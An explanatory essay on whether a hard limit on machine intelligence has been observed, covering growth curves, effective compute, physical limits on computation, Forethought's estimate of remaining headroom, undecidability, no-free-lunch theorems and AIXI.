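# Has a Hard Limit on Machine Intelligence Ever Been Observed?

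## What a limit on intelligence would be, and what it would take to observe one

Machine intelligence is the ability of computer systems to do things that people do with their minds, such as translating a text, proving a theorem or writing a program. This ability has grown quickly over the past decade. On several measures the growth has been exponential, multiplying the ability by about the same factor every year. It is an open question whether it can keep growing, and how far.

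People often conclude from years of unbroken exponential growth either that no limit exists, or that one must be near because nothing grows exponentially for ever. A commenter in *All exponentials are eventually S curves*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, claims to meet both kinds of people: a "vocal minority" who ignore the possibility of levelling off, and a larger group who think it imminent. The commenter adds that it is easy to be wrong in either direction by many factors of ten.

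The fact that growth must end somewhere does not show where it will end. *Exponential AI takeoff is a myth*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, starts from the flattening growth of human populations and scientific papers and concludes that AI will meet its limits at about the level of human knowledge, "give or take a magnitude". Even Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, a blog essay written against this kind of argument, grants that growth must end. But to locate the limit, the forum post needs separate evidence, such as the slowing of progress in computer chips, and its conclusion depends entirely on that evidence.

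A long stretch of exponential growth cannot show that AI has no limit, because growth toward a distant ceiling would look the same. A logistic curve, which is S-shaped, looks exponential at first and then levels off at a ceiling. If *y* is the current level, *L* the ceiling and *k* the initial growth rate, the growth rate at any moment is *k*(1 − *y*/*L*). At one hundredth of the ceiling, growth still runs at 99% of its initial rate, and no realistic measurement of AI progress could detect the difference. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) argues that an S-shape should be taken seriously for AI, but concedes that data alone cannot rule out either curve.

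### What the limit would apply to

Here, one system is more intelligent than another if it performs better on average across a broad range of tasks. This definition doesn't depend on whether a system is conscious or thinks like a human. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report on how AI might develop beyond the human level, uses the same idea, taken from a formal measure by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter.

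An obvious objection is that intelligence does not come in amounts. The essayist Mike Brock (2026) makes this objection in *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity*, borrowing the argument from the psychologist Joel Michell. Length is a quantity because a long length consists of shorter ones added together, and nobody has shown that intelligence has this structure. An IQ score ranks a person relative to other people, and someone with 140 does not have twice the intelligence of someone with 70. Brock compares it to the Mohs scale, which ranks minerals from 1 to 10 by which one scratches which. Topaz, corundum and diamond are one step apart, at 8, 9 and 10, but corundum is roughly twice as hard as topaz, and diamond is roughly four times as hard as corundum.

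This criticism seems right, and it undermines some popular claims, such as "Intelligence doubles every year," which has no clear meaning. An average over tasks also depends on how much weight each task gets, and changing the weights can reverse the ranking of two systems. *Is "intelligence" a simple scalar quantity?*, an online supplement to a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares on the dangers of superintelligence, accepts the criticism. It replies that animal intelligence isn't a single quantity either, yet humans are far more intelligent than chimpanzees, so a gap can be obvious even without a unit to measure it.

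A scale needs only an order from worse to better to have a limit. The Mohs scale of hardness has a top even though its steps are uneven. We can therefore ask of each task whether a best possible result exists and whether anything has reached it. Some measures also use units that add up as lengths do. The research group METR, for example, reports a *time horizon*, the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, has a time horizon of about four minutes. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) identifies this use of an outside scale as the key idea of the method, but also ties the number to METR's particular suite of software tasks. The four-minute figure therefore describes GPT-4's performance on those tasks, not its intelligence in general.

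### Five things that "limit" can mean

A *hard limit* is a level of performance that no machine can exceed, however it is built and however much is spent on it. The speed of light sets one such limit. London and Sydney are about 17,000 kilometres apart, so no machine in London can react to an event in Sydney in less than about 57 milliseconds. Genewein and colleagues list the speed of light among the fundamental limits on any future AI, but warn that such limits rarely settle whether a specific feat, such as "curing" ageing, is possible.

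A *resource limit* is the best performance possible with a fixed amount of energy, computation, data or time. In *Paul Christiano — Preventing an AI takeover*, the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel asked Christiano, an AI safety researcher, whether intelligence has an upper bound. Christiano compared this to asking for an upper bound on strength, and he split the question in two. If a machine can perform at most 10⁴⁰ operations, only finitely many programs fit within that budget. Given a definition of "best", one of those programs must be the best, or several must tie. The same reasoning applies to any fixed amount of computation, but it doesn't show how good the best program would be or how far it would surpass today's systems.

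The argument no longer applies if the budget can grow. A larger budget still admits every program that fitted into the smaller one, so the best score can never fall. But a sequence that never falls may grow without limit, like 1, 2, 3, or approach a ceiling, like ½, ¾, ⅞, and we can't tell which by counting programs. Christiano wrote that with unlimited computation there is "probably no" upper bound, but added that a machine with one definite goal has a best possible course of action, so in that sense a bound does exist. Finding it would mean something like simulating every universe the machine might be in, which is far too slow for any physical computer.

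Time is also a resource, and for some tasks it matters more than computation. The Korea Times' *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence* (2026) argues that AI does best where feedback is fast and clear, as in coding, and worse on a problem like curing cancer, where results come slowly. A more intelligent machine might choose better experiments and still have to wait for the results.

A *task ceiling* is the best possible result on a given task. In noughts and crosses, the best possible result against a careful opponent is a draw, however intelligent the player. A child can reach this ceiling. The limit is real, but it comes from the rules of the game, so reaching it doesn't show how much a machine could still improve at other tasks.

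A *test ceiling* is the point at which a test can no longer be used to tell stronger systems apart. An accountant and a great mathematician, for example, would both score 100% on a school arithmetic test. Scores can be misleading well before they reach 100%. If a system halved its errors every year, scoring 90%, 95%, 97.5% and 98.75%, its progress would look like a plateau on a chart, although its error rate was falling exponentially. According to Ge and colleagues, this is why METR's researchers stopped using accuracy scores to study whether progress was exponential and devised a measure with no built-in maximum.

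With *diminishing returns*, each further gain takes more resources than the one before, but there is no fixed stopping point. The Korea Times article cites work by the economist Nicholas Bloom and three co-authors, which found that doubling the density of computer chips now takes over 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. The doublings continued but grew more expensive. Such a process can end because the money runs out, even if physics would allow further progress.

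### Growth in what goes in and growth in what comes out

The physicist Albert Bartlett illustrated exponential growth with bacteria that double every minute and fill a bottle at noon. At 11:55, with five doublings to go, they take up 1/32 of the space, so the bottle is still 97% empty. *The AI Bottle: Applying the Arithmetic of Bartlett to Intelligence* (2026) applies the story to AI, with data and energy as the walls of the bottle. The arithmetic is sound, but Bartlett's bottle has a known size, and nobody has measured how far AI can grow before data and energy stop it.

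By the same arithmetic, a wrong guess about the bottle's size changes the predicted time only slightly. Each order of magnitude adds a little over three doublings, so a bottle a thousand times larger would be full at ten past twelve. While growth stays exponential, even a very high limit is reached soon, and a small error in predicting when growth stops leads to an enormous error in predicting how high it gets.

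The most measurable growth in AI has been in its inputs. Genewein and colleagues break this growth into three yearly factors. Better hardware gives about 1.5 times as much computation per dollar each year, a rate that has held for six decades. Investment in computing hardware has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year over the last decade. Multiplied together, these give 3.75, close to the fourfold yearly growth they report in the computation spent on the largest training runs, in which a model learns from data. Better algorithms contribute a factor of about 3, because each year developers need roughly a third of the previous year's computation to reach the same performance. The product of all three factors is 11.25, which Genewein and colleagues round down to ten.

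That product is the growth of *effective compute*, the amount of computation multiplied by how efficiently algorithms use it compared with a reference year. In an example from *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022), if new methods reach a fixed result with half of last year's computation, effective compute has doubled, even without new chips. For image recognition, the paper estimates a doubling time of just under nine months, which multiplies effective compute by about 2.5 each year.

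Genewein and colleagues say that the true rate could be significantly larger or smaller than tenfold, and they cite one estimate of 6 for algorithms alone, which would double the product. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), a paper on AI regulation, points out that effective compute is always relative to a chosen measure of performance and is harder to measure than plain computation. The computer-vision paper found that an earlier study had probably underestimated progress by setting its performance threshold low.

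None of this determines how fast capability grows. If capability were proportional to effective compute, it too would rise tenfold a year. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has instead proposed, in a line Brock quotes, that a model's intelligence "roughly equals the log of the resources used to train and run it". In that case, a tenfold rise in resources every year would add the same amount of capability each year, so capability would grow linearly while resources grew exponentially. A logarithm has no maximum, so returns can diminish this severely without a ceiling. If each tenfold increase instead closed half of the remaining gap to some best possible score, there would be a ceiling, and each increase would add half as much as the one before.

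All three relations fit the same data on chips and spending. Genewein and colleagues think that capability could grow linearly, exponentially or anywhere in between, and they read recent test results as a sign that growth has lately been faster than linear. The exponential growth of inputs is therefore almost worthless as evidence for or against a limit, and one has to look at performance instead.

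### When a plateau would count as a limit

If performance on some important task stopped improving, one would want three things to be true before counting that as an observed limit.

To observe a limit, we would need to see growth stop while the inputs kept rising. The world airspeed record has stood for decades at about 3,500 kilometres an hour. According to Astral Codex Ten, ramjet engines could go no faster, and no country had the will to pay for whatever might come next. A plateau like that is partly the result of people choosing not to spend more. In AI, the inputs to watch are chips, money, data and researchers. Effective compute is a poor guide here because its algorithmic part comes from comparing how much computation two methods need for the same result, and that comparison can't be made for a result nobody can reach.

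To show a hard limit, other designs must also stop at the same level. Propeller aircraft reached a limit, but jets exceeded it. Ge and colleagues suspect that something similar has happened in AI. They hypothesize that the gains from making language models larger levelled off, and that a newer technique, training models to reason step by step before they answer, kept overall capability rising. They model total capability as a product of logistic curves, one for each technology, and prove that the product keeps rising, at a gradually falling rate, until the last curve has passed its midpoint. Total capability can therefore keep growing after one technology levels off, though this depends on somebody finding the next one. The designs must also differ substantially, since ten models that learned from the same text might all stop at the same point because of that text.

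Finally, the test must have been able to measure better performance than it recorded. A run of scores just under 100% fails this condition, and a time horizon can fail it too. If the longest tasks in the suite take a day, the suite cannot distinguish a system that could do a week's work from one that could do a month's.

Noughts and crosses meets all three conditions. More practice or computation brings no improvement against a careful opponent, a person and a computer program both stop at a draw, and the scoring allows for wins that neither achieves. The game is also small enough that a person can check every position and prove that a draw is the best result. For broader abilities, nobody can try every design, so even a plateau that met all three conditions would be strong evidence but not proof. Establishing a hard limit requires an argument that covers machines nobody has built yet, and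 physics is a natural place to look for one.

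## Physical limits on computation and how far away they are

Every computer needs energy to run, matter to hold its data and time to send signals between its parts. Physics limits what it can do with each of these resources.

### The energy needed to erase a bit

A *bit* is the smallest unit of information, a 0 or a 1. In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, argued that erasing one bit must release at least *kT* ln 2 of heat, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin), *T* is the temperature in kelvins and ln 2 is about 0.69. At room temperature, about 300 kelvins, that minimum is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. At this limit, one joule, roughly the energy needed to lift an apple by a metre, would be enough to erase about 3.5 × 10²⁰ bits.

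The reason is that the basic laws of motion never merge two different states into one. Suppose a memory cell holds either 0 or 1, and a computer resets it to 0 in both cases. The difference between the two cases must survive in the random motion of the surrounding molecules, which is heat. The same applies to any operation whose inputs can't be worked out from its output. An AND gate takes two bits and returns 1 only if both are 1. An output of 0 could have come from three different pairs of inputs, so the gate has lost information. A NOT gate, which turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0, loses no information, so there is no minimum amount of heat it must produce. The mathematician John von Neumann had speculated that every logical operation must dissipate *kT* ln 2 of energy. Seth Lloyd's *Ultimate physical limits to computation* explains that Landauer's more careful version proved him wrong.

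Landauer's principle has good laboratory support. In 2012 physicists in Lyon, Augsburg and Kaiserslautern made the first measurement of the heat released by erasing a single bit. In 2016 another group flipped a tiny magnetic bit using about 4.2 × 10⁻²¹ joules, only 44% above the minimum the principle sets. A real computer could not quite reach that minimum, because faster erasure releases more heat and the minimum applies to infinitely slow erasure. Some philosophers of physics have called the usual derivation circular, but most physicists accept the principle.

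The formula also depends on temperature, so a colder computer needs less energy per bit. On Earth this doesn't help, since a refrigerator would use at least as much energy as the cold computer saved. In deep space, where the background temperature is about 3 kelvins, erasing a bit could take a hundredth of the energy it takes at room temperature.

### Computing without erasing

In 1973 Charles Bennett showed that a computer can carry out any computation using only *reversible* operations, whose inputs can always be recovered from their outputs. One such operation, the Toffoli gate, takes three bits and returns three. The first two pass through unchanged, and the third flips only if the first two are both 1. If the third bit starts as 0, it ends as the AND of the other two. Because the gate erases no information, Landauer's principle sets no minimum on its energy use. In principle, the machine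 could recover the energy it uses for each operation.

In practice, a reversible computer would still erase some information. Components make errors, and Lloyd points out that a computer has to push the record of each corrected error into its surroundings, which takes *kT* ln 2 of energy per bit. A reversible computer must also keep information that an ordinary one would throw away.

There is some experimental evidence that reversible logic can avoid Landauer's limit. *Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation* (Markov, 2014) describes superconducting circuits that ran at 4 kelvins and used less energy than Landauer's threshold for erasing information. Markov adds that these circuits apparently do not scale and are no more practical than cooled conventional chips. Conventional chips also lose 30–60% of their energy in wires and in the repeaters that boost signals along them, so making only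 the logic reversible would leave much of the energy loss in place.

Landauer's principle is therefore a limit on computers that erase information. Nearly all present computers do, but a future one might erase very little.

### Limits on speed, memory and distance

Even a reversible computer has a maximum speed. Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin proved that a quantum system with average energy *E*, measured from its lowest possible energy, takes at least π*ħ*/2*E* to change into a clearly distinguishable state. Here *ħ* is the reduced Planck constant, 1.05 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds. Flipping a bit is such a change, so a computer with energy *E* can perform at most 2*E*/π*ħ* flips a second, or about 6 × 10³³ for each joule it contains. Dividing that energy equally among a thousand gates doesn't raise the total, because each gate then runs a thousand times more slowly.

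Hans-Joachim Bremermann had proposed a similar bound in 1962. He combined Einstein's *E* = *mc*² with the uncertainty principle of quantum mechanics to get *c*²/*h* (where *h* is 2π*ħ*), or about 1.4 × 10⁵⁰ bits per second per kilogram. Using all of *mc*² as the energy in the Margolus–Levitin formula gives exactly four times Bremermann's figure. Lloyd reports that critics thought Bremermann had misread the uncertainty principle, which is one reason to prefer the later theorem.

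Experimental quantum computers already flip bits at the Margolus–Levitin speed, according to both Lloyd and *Natural Intelligence* (2025), a paper on information processing in living things. But that speed is based only on the tiny energy of the interaction between a bit and the field that flips it, and nearly all of the machine's energy remains in its mass. Theoretical papers from 2017 and 2018 also describe ways to chain computations together so that the energy needed per step could be arbitrarily small. If they are right, the Margolus–Levitin theorem limits changes of state but not computation itself, and the figures derived from it are less certain than they seem.

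In 1981 Jacob Bekenstein derived a limit on memory. A sphere of radius *R* containing energy *E* can hold at most 2π*RE*/(*ħc* ln 2) bits, which is about 1.6 × 10⁴² bits for a kilogram of matter in a one-litre sphere. Bekenstein reached the bound by imagining a box dropped into a black hole. If the box held more information than this, the total disorder of the universe would fall, which the second law of thermodynamics forbids. Horacio Casini proved a version of the bound from quantum field theory in 2008. The support for it is theoretical, since nobody can store information densely enough to test it.

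The speed of light limits how quickly the parts of a computer can communicate. Nvidia's H100, a chip widely used for AI, runs 1.83 billion cycles a second, and light travels 16 centimetres in one cycle, as Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) note in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*. A signal would take 42 milliseconds to cross a computer as wide as the Earth, and a single H100 runs nearly 80 million cycles in that time.

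Markov considers most physical limits far too loose to matter to engineers, but he makes an exception for a result about distance that Fisher published in 1988. Imagine processors filling space in every direction, each able to signal only to its neighbours. In *t* steps, a signal can travel past at most *t* processors in any direction, so the number that can contribute to an answer grows as *t*³. Each of them can do *t* steps of work, which makes *t*⁴ steps in all. A task that takes one processor a trillion steps must therefore take at least about a thousand, however many processors somebody adds. On a flat chip, where signals can spread in only two dimensions, it must take at least about ten thousand. (Both figures ignore constant factors.)

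### Lloyd's one-kilogram computer

Lloyd used these bounds to calculate the most that a one-kilogram, one-litre computer could do. He assumed that all of its mass was available as energy, which gives *mc*² = 9 × 10¹⁶ joules. With that much energy, the Margolus–Levitin formula gives a maximum of 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second.

To find the memory capacity, Lloyd calculated how many states a litre of radiation with that energy could be in. He got about 2 × 10³¹ bits, far fewer than Bekenstein's bound allows. Each bit could flip about 10¹⁹ times a second, or billions of times while a signal crosses the machine. Lloyd compares the computer, which would have a temperature of around 590 million kelvins, to a thermonuclear explosion.

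Cooling a computer running at the maximum speed would be close to impossible. It could get rid of errors only by radiating them from its surface, so it could tolerate at most one error in ten billion operations. Even at that error rate, it would need an energy throughput of 4 × 10²⁶ watts, slightly more than the Sun gives off. Lloyd took this as a reason to run such a computer well below the maximum speed.

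He also estimated how fast a kilogram of ordinary matter could compute without turning into a fireball. It contains about 10²⁵ atomic nuclei. If each stored one bit, and ordinary electromagnetic forces flipped it 10¹⁵ times a second, the total would be 10⁴⁰ operations a second. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ multiplications or additions a second, each of which involves thousands of transistors. Even if every transistor switch counts as a separate operation, the kilogram of matter could in principle compute about 10²⁰ times faster.

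The true maximum may be lower than these upper bounds. *Fundamental gravitational limitations to quantum computing* argues that gravity lowers Lloyd's maximum by three orders of magnitude for parallel computation and by nine for serial computation, in which each step waits for the one before. For ordinary matter, the serial maximum falls only from 10⁴⁰ to 10³⁹ operations a second. Nobody knows how to build any of these machines. Lloyd calculated that computers would need 250 years of Moore's law, with performance doubling every two years, to reach the limit for his laptop, and he thought it highly unlikely that the doublings would last.

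### How much better chips could get

Present chips reach their practical limits long before the physical ones. The main obstacle to improving them is energy use, and the heat it produces has already ended the rise in clock speeds. *The Shared Prosperity Internet (2026)*, a paper on future communication networks, notes that current processors still use far more energy than Landauer's minimum.

To estimate how far the current type of chip can improve, Ho and colleagues added the energy needed to switch transistors to the energy needed to charge the wires between them. A transistor has to hold its bit reliably against random disturbances, so they assumed that each switch uses between 3 × 10⁻²⁰ and 10⁻¹⁸ joules, roughly 10 to 350 times Landauer's minimum. Multiplying two 4-bit numbers takes between 30 and 3,000 switches. The energy needed to charge a wire depends on its length, its capacity to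 hold charge and the square of the voltage.

None of these numbers is known precisely, so Ho and colleagues drew values at random from a plausible range for each and repeated the calculation many times. The typical result was 4.7 × 10¹⁵ four-bit operations per joule, with a standard deviation of about a factor of five either way. The H100 manages 1.4 × 10¹² operations per joule, but on 16-bit numbers. Assuming that the energy cost rises with the square of the number of bits, they converted their limit to 2.9 × 10¹⁴ sixteen-bit operations. That leaves room for a roughly 200-fold improvement. (They quote Landauer's minimum as 4 × 10⁻²¹ joules, which leaves out the ln 2, but the slip is tiny next to the ranges they use.)

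Energy efficiency in graphics chips has doubled about every 2.7 years. At that pace, a 200-fold improvement would take around 21 years. The limit applies only to digital chips that store bits as electric charge, erase information as they go and keep memory separate from logic, so a different design could exceed it.

Chipmakers have overcome an apparent physical limit before. They print circuits with light, and optical theory seemed to rule out features smaller than about 69 nanometres with their 193-nanometre lasers. Markov recounts how they still used the same light to make chips of the 22-nanometre and later the 14-nanometre generation. One method was to distort the pattern in advance so that the blurred image came out right. The optical theory was correct, but people had wrongly assumed that the pattern had to look like the finished circuit.

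### Forethought's estimate of the room left

Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), of the research organisation Forethought, tried to estimate how much further AI as a whole can improve. They call their paper, *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, a rough research note. They measure improvement in effective compute and look separately at better chips, more chips and better software.

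One estimate for chips starts from Landauer's principle, which permits about 3 × 10²⁰ bit erasures per joule. An arithmetic operation that takes in two 8-bit numbers and outputs one erases at least eight bits. Rounding this to ten to allow for intermediate steps gives a maximum of 3 × 10¹⁹ operations per joule. Today's chips are put at about 10¹³, which leaves room for around 6.5 orders of magnitude of improvement, reported as roughly six. The current type of chip is estimated to be capable of about two of these.

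The figure for today's chips is fairly reliable. The H100's 1.4 × 10¹² is for 16-bit numbers, and the squared rule that Ho and colleagues use would make it about 5.6 × 10¹² for 8-bit numbers. If efficiency has kept doubling every 2.7 years since they wrote, the best chips of 2026 should manage around 1.2 × 10¹³. This is an extrapolation, but using the H100's 16-bit figure instead would only increase the remaining room from 6.5 to 7.3 orders of magnitude.

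The assumption of ten erasures per operation seems more doubtful. In the layout that Ho and colleagues describe, a 4-bit multiplier contains 28 gates and adders, and an 8-bit one would need about four times as many. If each discards about one bit, an ordinary multiplier erases over a hundred bits per operation, and the remaining room for improvement shrinks to about 5.5 orders of magnitude. Reaching ten erasures would require a circuit that was already largely reversible. Landauer's constant comes from physics, but the estimate of six orders of magnitude also depends on a guess about circuit design, and fully reversible chips could exceed it.

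Davidson and colleagues treat energy as the limit on the number of chips. They estimate that AI chips use 0.1–0.3% of the world's electricity, and that this share could perhaps rise a hundredfold, to 10–30%. Solar power on Earth could increase the energy available to the economy about 3,000-fold. Together, these increases multiply to a factor of 300,000, or a little over five orders of magnitude. Capturing all of the Sun's output from space would add about nine more orders of magnitude.

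People use energy at a rate of about 2 × 10¹³ watts, so 3,000 times as much would be roughly a third of all the sunlight that reaches the Earth. The amount of sunlight is a physical fact, but it is a guess that anyone would cover so much of the planet with solar panels or give AI up to 30% of the power. The nine further orders of magnitude require machinery around the Sun that nobody knows how to build. Davidson and colleagues set aside human constraints such as regulation, so their totals are closer to a maximum than to a forecast.

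The software estimate uses hardly any physics. It starts with a figure of 10²⁴ operations for the learning a person does in a lifetime and a guess of 10²⁹ for training GPT-6, which OpenAI had not yet released. If each operation were as useful in the machine as in the brain, the machine would be five orders of magnitude less efficient, and better software could at least close that gap. The estimate adds another 4 to 12 orders of magnitude because people spend little of their lives studying, could learn from better material, and have brains that evolved under biological constraints. The total is 9 to 17, and the estimate uses the midpoint, 13.

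Their estimate for software is 13 orders of magnitude, with a range of 9 to 17. That range spans eight orders of magnitude, which is more than their entire estimate for chip efficiency. The software figure is a guess, since no law of physics determines how far away the best possible learning method is. In total, they estimate about 24 orders of magnitude of effective compute using energy on Earth and 33 using the Sun, and 13 of the orders of magnitude in each total come from this guess.

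### Why growth in computation must end

Excluding software, the estimate leaves room for about 11 orders of magnitude of growth on Earth (six from efficiency and five from production) and 20 with the whole output of the Sun. If total AI computation grew fourfold a year, the rate Genewein and colleagues give for the largest training runs, it would use up about 0.6 orders of magnitude (log₁₀ 4) each year. Eleven orders of magnitude would then last 18 years, and 20 would last 33. If computation only doubled each year, they would last 37 and 66 years.

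Even 18 years is optimistic unless chips improve faster than they have. If efficiency doubles every 2.7 years and computation grows fourfold every year, energy use must triple every year. AI would then go from 0.1–0.3% of the world's electricity to 10–30% in about four years, and would use up the five orders of magnitude of Earth-based production in about ten. These dates are not predictions, because total computation need not grow as fast as the largest training runs, and chips can save energy by using less precise numbers. But at close to the present rate of growth, energy would become a serious constraint long before chips came near Landauer's limit.

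The conclusion that growth must end doesn't depend on Forethought's figures. *Natural Intelligence* repeats a calculation that the universe can have performed at most 10¹²⁰ operations in its history. If training runs started at 10²⁹ operations and grew fourfold every year, they would pass that number in about 150 years.

Expanding into space would not let computation grow exponentially forever either. Nothing travels faster than light, so the volume a civilisation can reach grows at most with the cube of time, and in the long run the matter and energy inside it grow no faster. The Margolus–Levitin bound, if it holds for computation generally, limits how many operations per second each joule can support. A quantity that doubles at regular intervals eventually overtakes one that grows with the cube of time, so computation could keep growing for a very long time, but not exponentially.

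### Why this does not fix a ceiling on intelligence

Physics proves that some limit on machine intelligence exists. A machine of a given size that must answer within a given time can perform only a finite number of operations. By Christiano's counting argument, for any task with a definite score, there must be a program within that limit that no other can outscore. But the physical bounds can't show how good that program is, because they limit the number of operations without measuring what those operations achieve.

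A better algorithm can greatly reduce the computation a task needs without any improvement in hardware. To add up all the whole numbers from one to a trillion, one program might perform about a trillion additions. Another could use the formula *n*(*n* + 1)/2, which needs one addition, one multiplication and one division. The second program reduces the number of operations by more than 11 orders of magnitude, as much as Forethought's whole estimate for hardware on Earth.

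Harder tasks rarely have such a neat shortcut, but the same thing happens to a lesser degree. Genewein and colleagues give the example of chess engines, which examine only a small part of the possible continuations, relying on assumptions about which moves deserve attention. An engine that examined every continuation would need far more computation than is feasible to play as well as today's best. Genewein and colleagues warn that such assumptions usually involve a tradeoff, because a system that is efficient on the problems they fit may have a lower maximum performance across problems in general. Better software can therefore have limits too, but they don't follow from Landauer's principle or the speed of light.

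Physical limits can rule out some ways of breaking a code. A computer with the mass of the Earth, running at Bremermann's limit, could try every possible 256-bit key in about two minutes, but it would need nearly 10⁷² years for a 512-bit key. Trying every 512-bit key is therefore impossible in practice, but the limit doesn't rule out other methods. If somebody found a mathematical weakness in the cipher, an ordinary laptop might break it in an afternoon.

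Nobody has derived from physics how much intelligence the remaining computation could add. Under Altman's logarithmic rule, 20 more orders of magnitude would bring 20 equal gains. If each order of magnitude instead halved the gap to the best possible score, the same 20 would close all but a millionth of it, mostly in the first few. The physical limits on computation are the same in both cases, so finding a ceiling on what a machine can achieve requires looking at the problems it is trying to solve.

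## What no algorithm can do: undecidability and unpredictability

Mathematicians have proved that no program, including any future AI, can solve every case of certain problems, however much time and memory it has. By contrast, theorems about transformers, the design behind most current language models, apply only to that design. Hard limits on machines therefore exist, but it is less clear that any of them prevents a machine from doing something people want it to do.

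### The halting problem

A program that counts to ten stops, while one that keeps adding 1 to a number never does. In 1936 the British mathematician Alan Turing proved that no program can correctly determine, for every program, whether it will stop.

Suppose a program H, given the text of any program and an input, always reports correctly whether that program would stop on that input. A programmer could then use H to build another program, D. Given the text of a program P, D runs H to check whether P would stop if it received its own text as input. If H reports that P would stop, D goes into an endless loop. Otherwise, D stops.

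When D runs on its own text, it loops forever if H reports that it will stop, and stops if H reports that it will run forever. H is wrong either way, so no such program can exist.

In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice extended the result to nearly every question about what programs compute. No program can tell, for every piece of software, whether it does what its specification requires. The proof only rules out a checker that always answers and is never wrong. A checker can still answer "don't know" in hard cases, and programmers can write software that is easier to check. In the 2000s researchers at Microsoft built Terminator, a tool that could prove that many Windows device drivers never get stuck.

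A real computer also has finite memory. With *n* bits it has 2ⁿ possible states, so a program that has run for more than 2ⁿ steps without new input must have returned to an earlier state and will never stop. The halting problem for such a computer can therefore be solved in principle, though usually far too slowly to be useful.

People can't solve the general halting problem either. In 1742 Christian Goldbach conjectured that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. A short program could check the even numbers one by one and stop at the first exception. It would stop only if Goldbach was wrong, and after nearly three centuries mathematicians still don't know whether he was.

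### Gödel's incompleteness theorem

Mathematicians prove theorems from axioms, which are statements they accept without proof. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that no such list of axioms can settle every question about whole numbers. His first incompleteness theorem covers any set of axioms that a program could list and that is strong enough for basic arithmetic. If the axioms don't contradict each other, there is a statement about whole numbers that they can neither prove nor disprove. (Gödel's own proof needed a slightly stronger condition, which J. Barkley Rosser removed in 1936.)

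A version of the theorem follows from the halting problem. Suppose that, for every program that runs for ever, a set of true axioms were enough to prove that it never stops. A computer could then settle any halting question by running the program while checking every possible proof in turn. Eventually either the program would stop or the computer would find a proof that it never will. Turing showed that no method can settle every halting question, so there must be a program that runs for ever but can't be proved to do so from the axioms.

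Ganguly (2025), in *Dual Computational Horizons*, points out that this limit doesn't depend on how much computing power a reasoner has. The philosopher John Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose argued that the limit doesn't apply to people, because a mathematician can see that Gödel's unprovable statement is true. But the mathematician can see this only by knowing that the axioms are free of contradiction, and for powerful axioms nobody knows that for certain. A machine could add the same assumption as a new axiom and prove the statement too, so the theorem gives people no advantage over machines.

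A few famous questions cannot be answered from the standard axioms of mathematics. One is the continuum hypothesis, which claims that no infinite set is larger than the set of whole numbers but smaller than the set of points on a line. Gödel and Paul Cohen showed that the axioms can neither disprove nor prove it. To settle it, any machine, however intelligent, would have to argue for new axioms, as human mathematicians do.

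Incompleteness has not stopped machines from doing a lot of new mathematics. Genewein and colleagues mention an OpenAI project that produced hundreds of mathematical manuscripts in a single batch, many with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Gödel's theorem applies to Lean too, but it guarantees only that some statements are unprovable there, and those need not be ones anybody wants to prove.

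### No free lunch

The no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in the 1990s, show that if every possible problem is equally likely, every learning method has the same average accuracy on cases it hasn't seen. A companion result covers methods of searching for the best solution to a problem. These theorems seem to threaten the idea of general intelligence.

Suppose a machine has to predict the last digit in a sequence of ten 0s and 1s, and the first nine are all 0. Of the 1,024 possible sequences, two begin with nine zeros, one ending in 0 and the other in 1. If all 1,024 are equally likely, the last digit is as likely to be 0 as 1, and no AI could predict it better than a coin toss.

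The theorem is correct, but it assumes a world with almost no patterns. Of all the sequences of a given length, fewer than one in 500,000 can be produced by a program at least 20 bits shorter than the sequence itself. Real data has many more patterns. Ordinary software can compress an English text to less than half its size, because some letters and words are much more likely than others. If all sequences were equally likely, human intelligence would be useless too.

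The theorem does show that every learner needs assumptions about which patterns to expect. *Are We Ready for AI-Driven Discovery?* (Grosso, Mikuni and Heinrich, 2026), a review of machine learning in fundamental physics, lists these assumptions among the limits that larger models can't overcome. It also points out that no later analysis can recover information that an experiment failed to record. The Large Hadron Collider produces 40 million proton collisions a second, and its electronics have microseconds to select which to keep. No AI, however intelligent, could study the individual collisions that the electronics discarded.

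### The most intelligent possible agent

There is one well-known attempt to define a maximum of intelligence. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed scoring an agent, meaning anything that acts and receives observations and rewards, by how well it does across all environments that a computer could simulate:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−*K*(μ)) · *V*(π, μ)

Here π is the agent and the sum runs over every such environment μ. *V*(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1. *K*(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the environment. Simple environments count for more, and one whose program is ten bits longer has about a thousandth of the weight. If the programs are suitably encoded, the weights sum to at most 1, so no agent can score above 1.

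Unlike the no-free-lunch theorem, this formula gives more weight to worlds with patterns, so some agents do better than others. The best is AIXI, which Hutter described in 2000. Before every action, AIXI considers all the programs that could be producing its environment and drops those that don't fit what it has observed. It gives each remaining program a weight according to its length, works out the weighted average reward for every possible course of action, and begins the best one.

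On this one measure, a hard limit exists by definition. No agent can score higher than AIXI, because the score is a weighted average of rewards and AIXI chooses its actions to maximise that average. Genewein and colleagues, who include Legg and Hutter, describe this kind of "Universal AI" as the endpoint of the continuum of machine intelligence.

No computer can run AIXI. To discard the programs that don't fit its observations, AIXI would need to know what every program does, including those that run forever without producing anything, which would require solving the halting problem. Hutter also described a version that considers only programs up to a certain length and running time. It is computable, but the work doubles with every extra bit of length. There are some 10³⁰¹ programs of up to 1,000 bits (about two lines of text), far more than the 10¹²⁰ operations the universe has performed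 to date.

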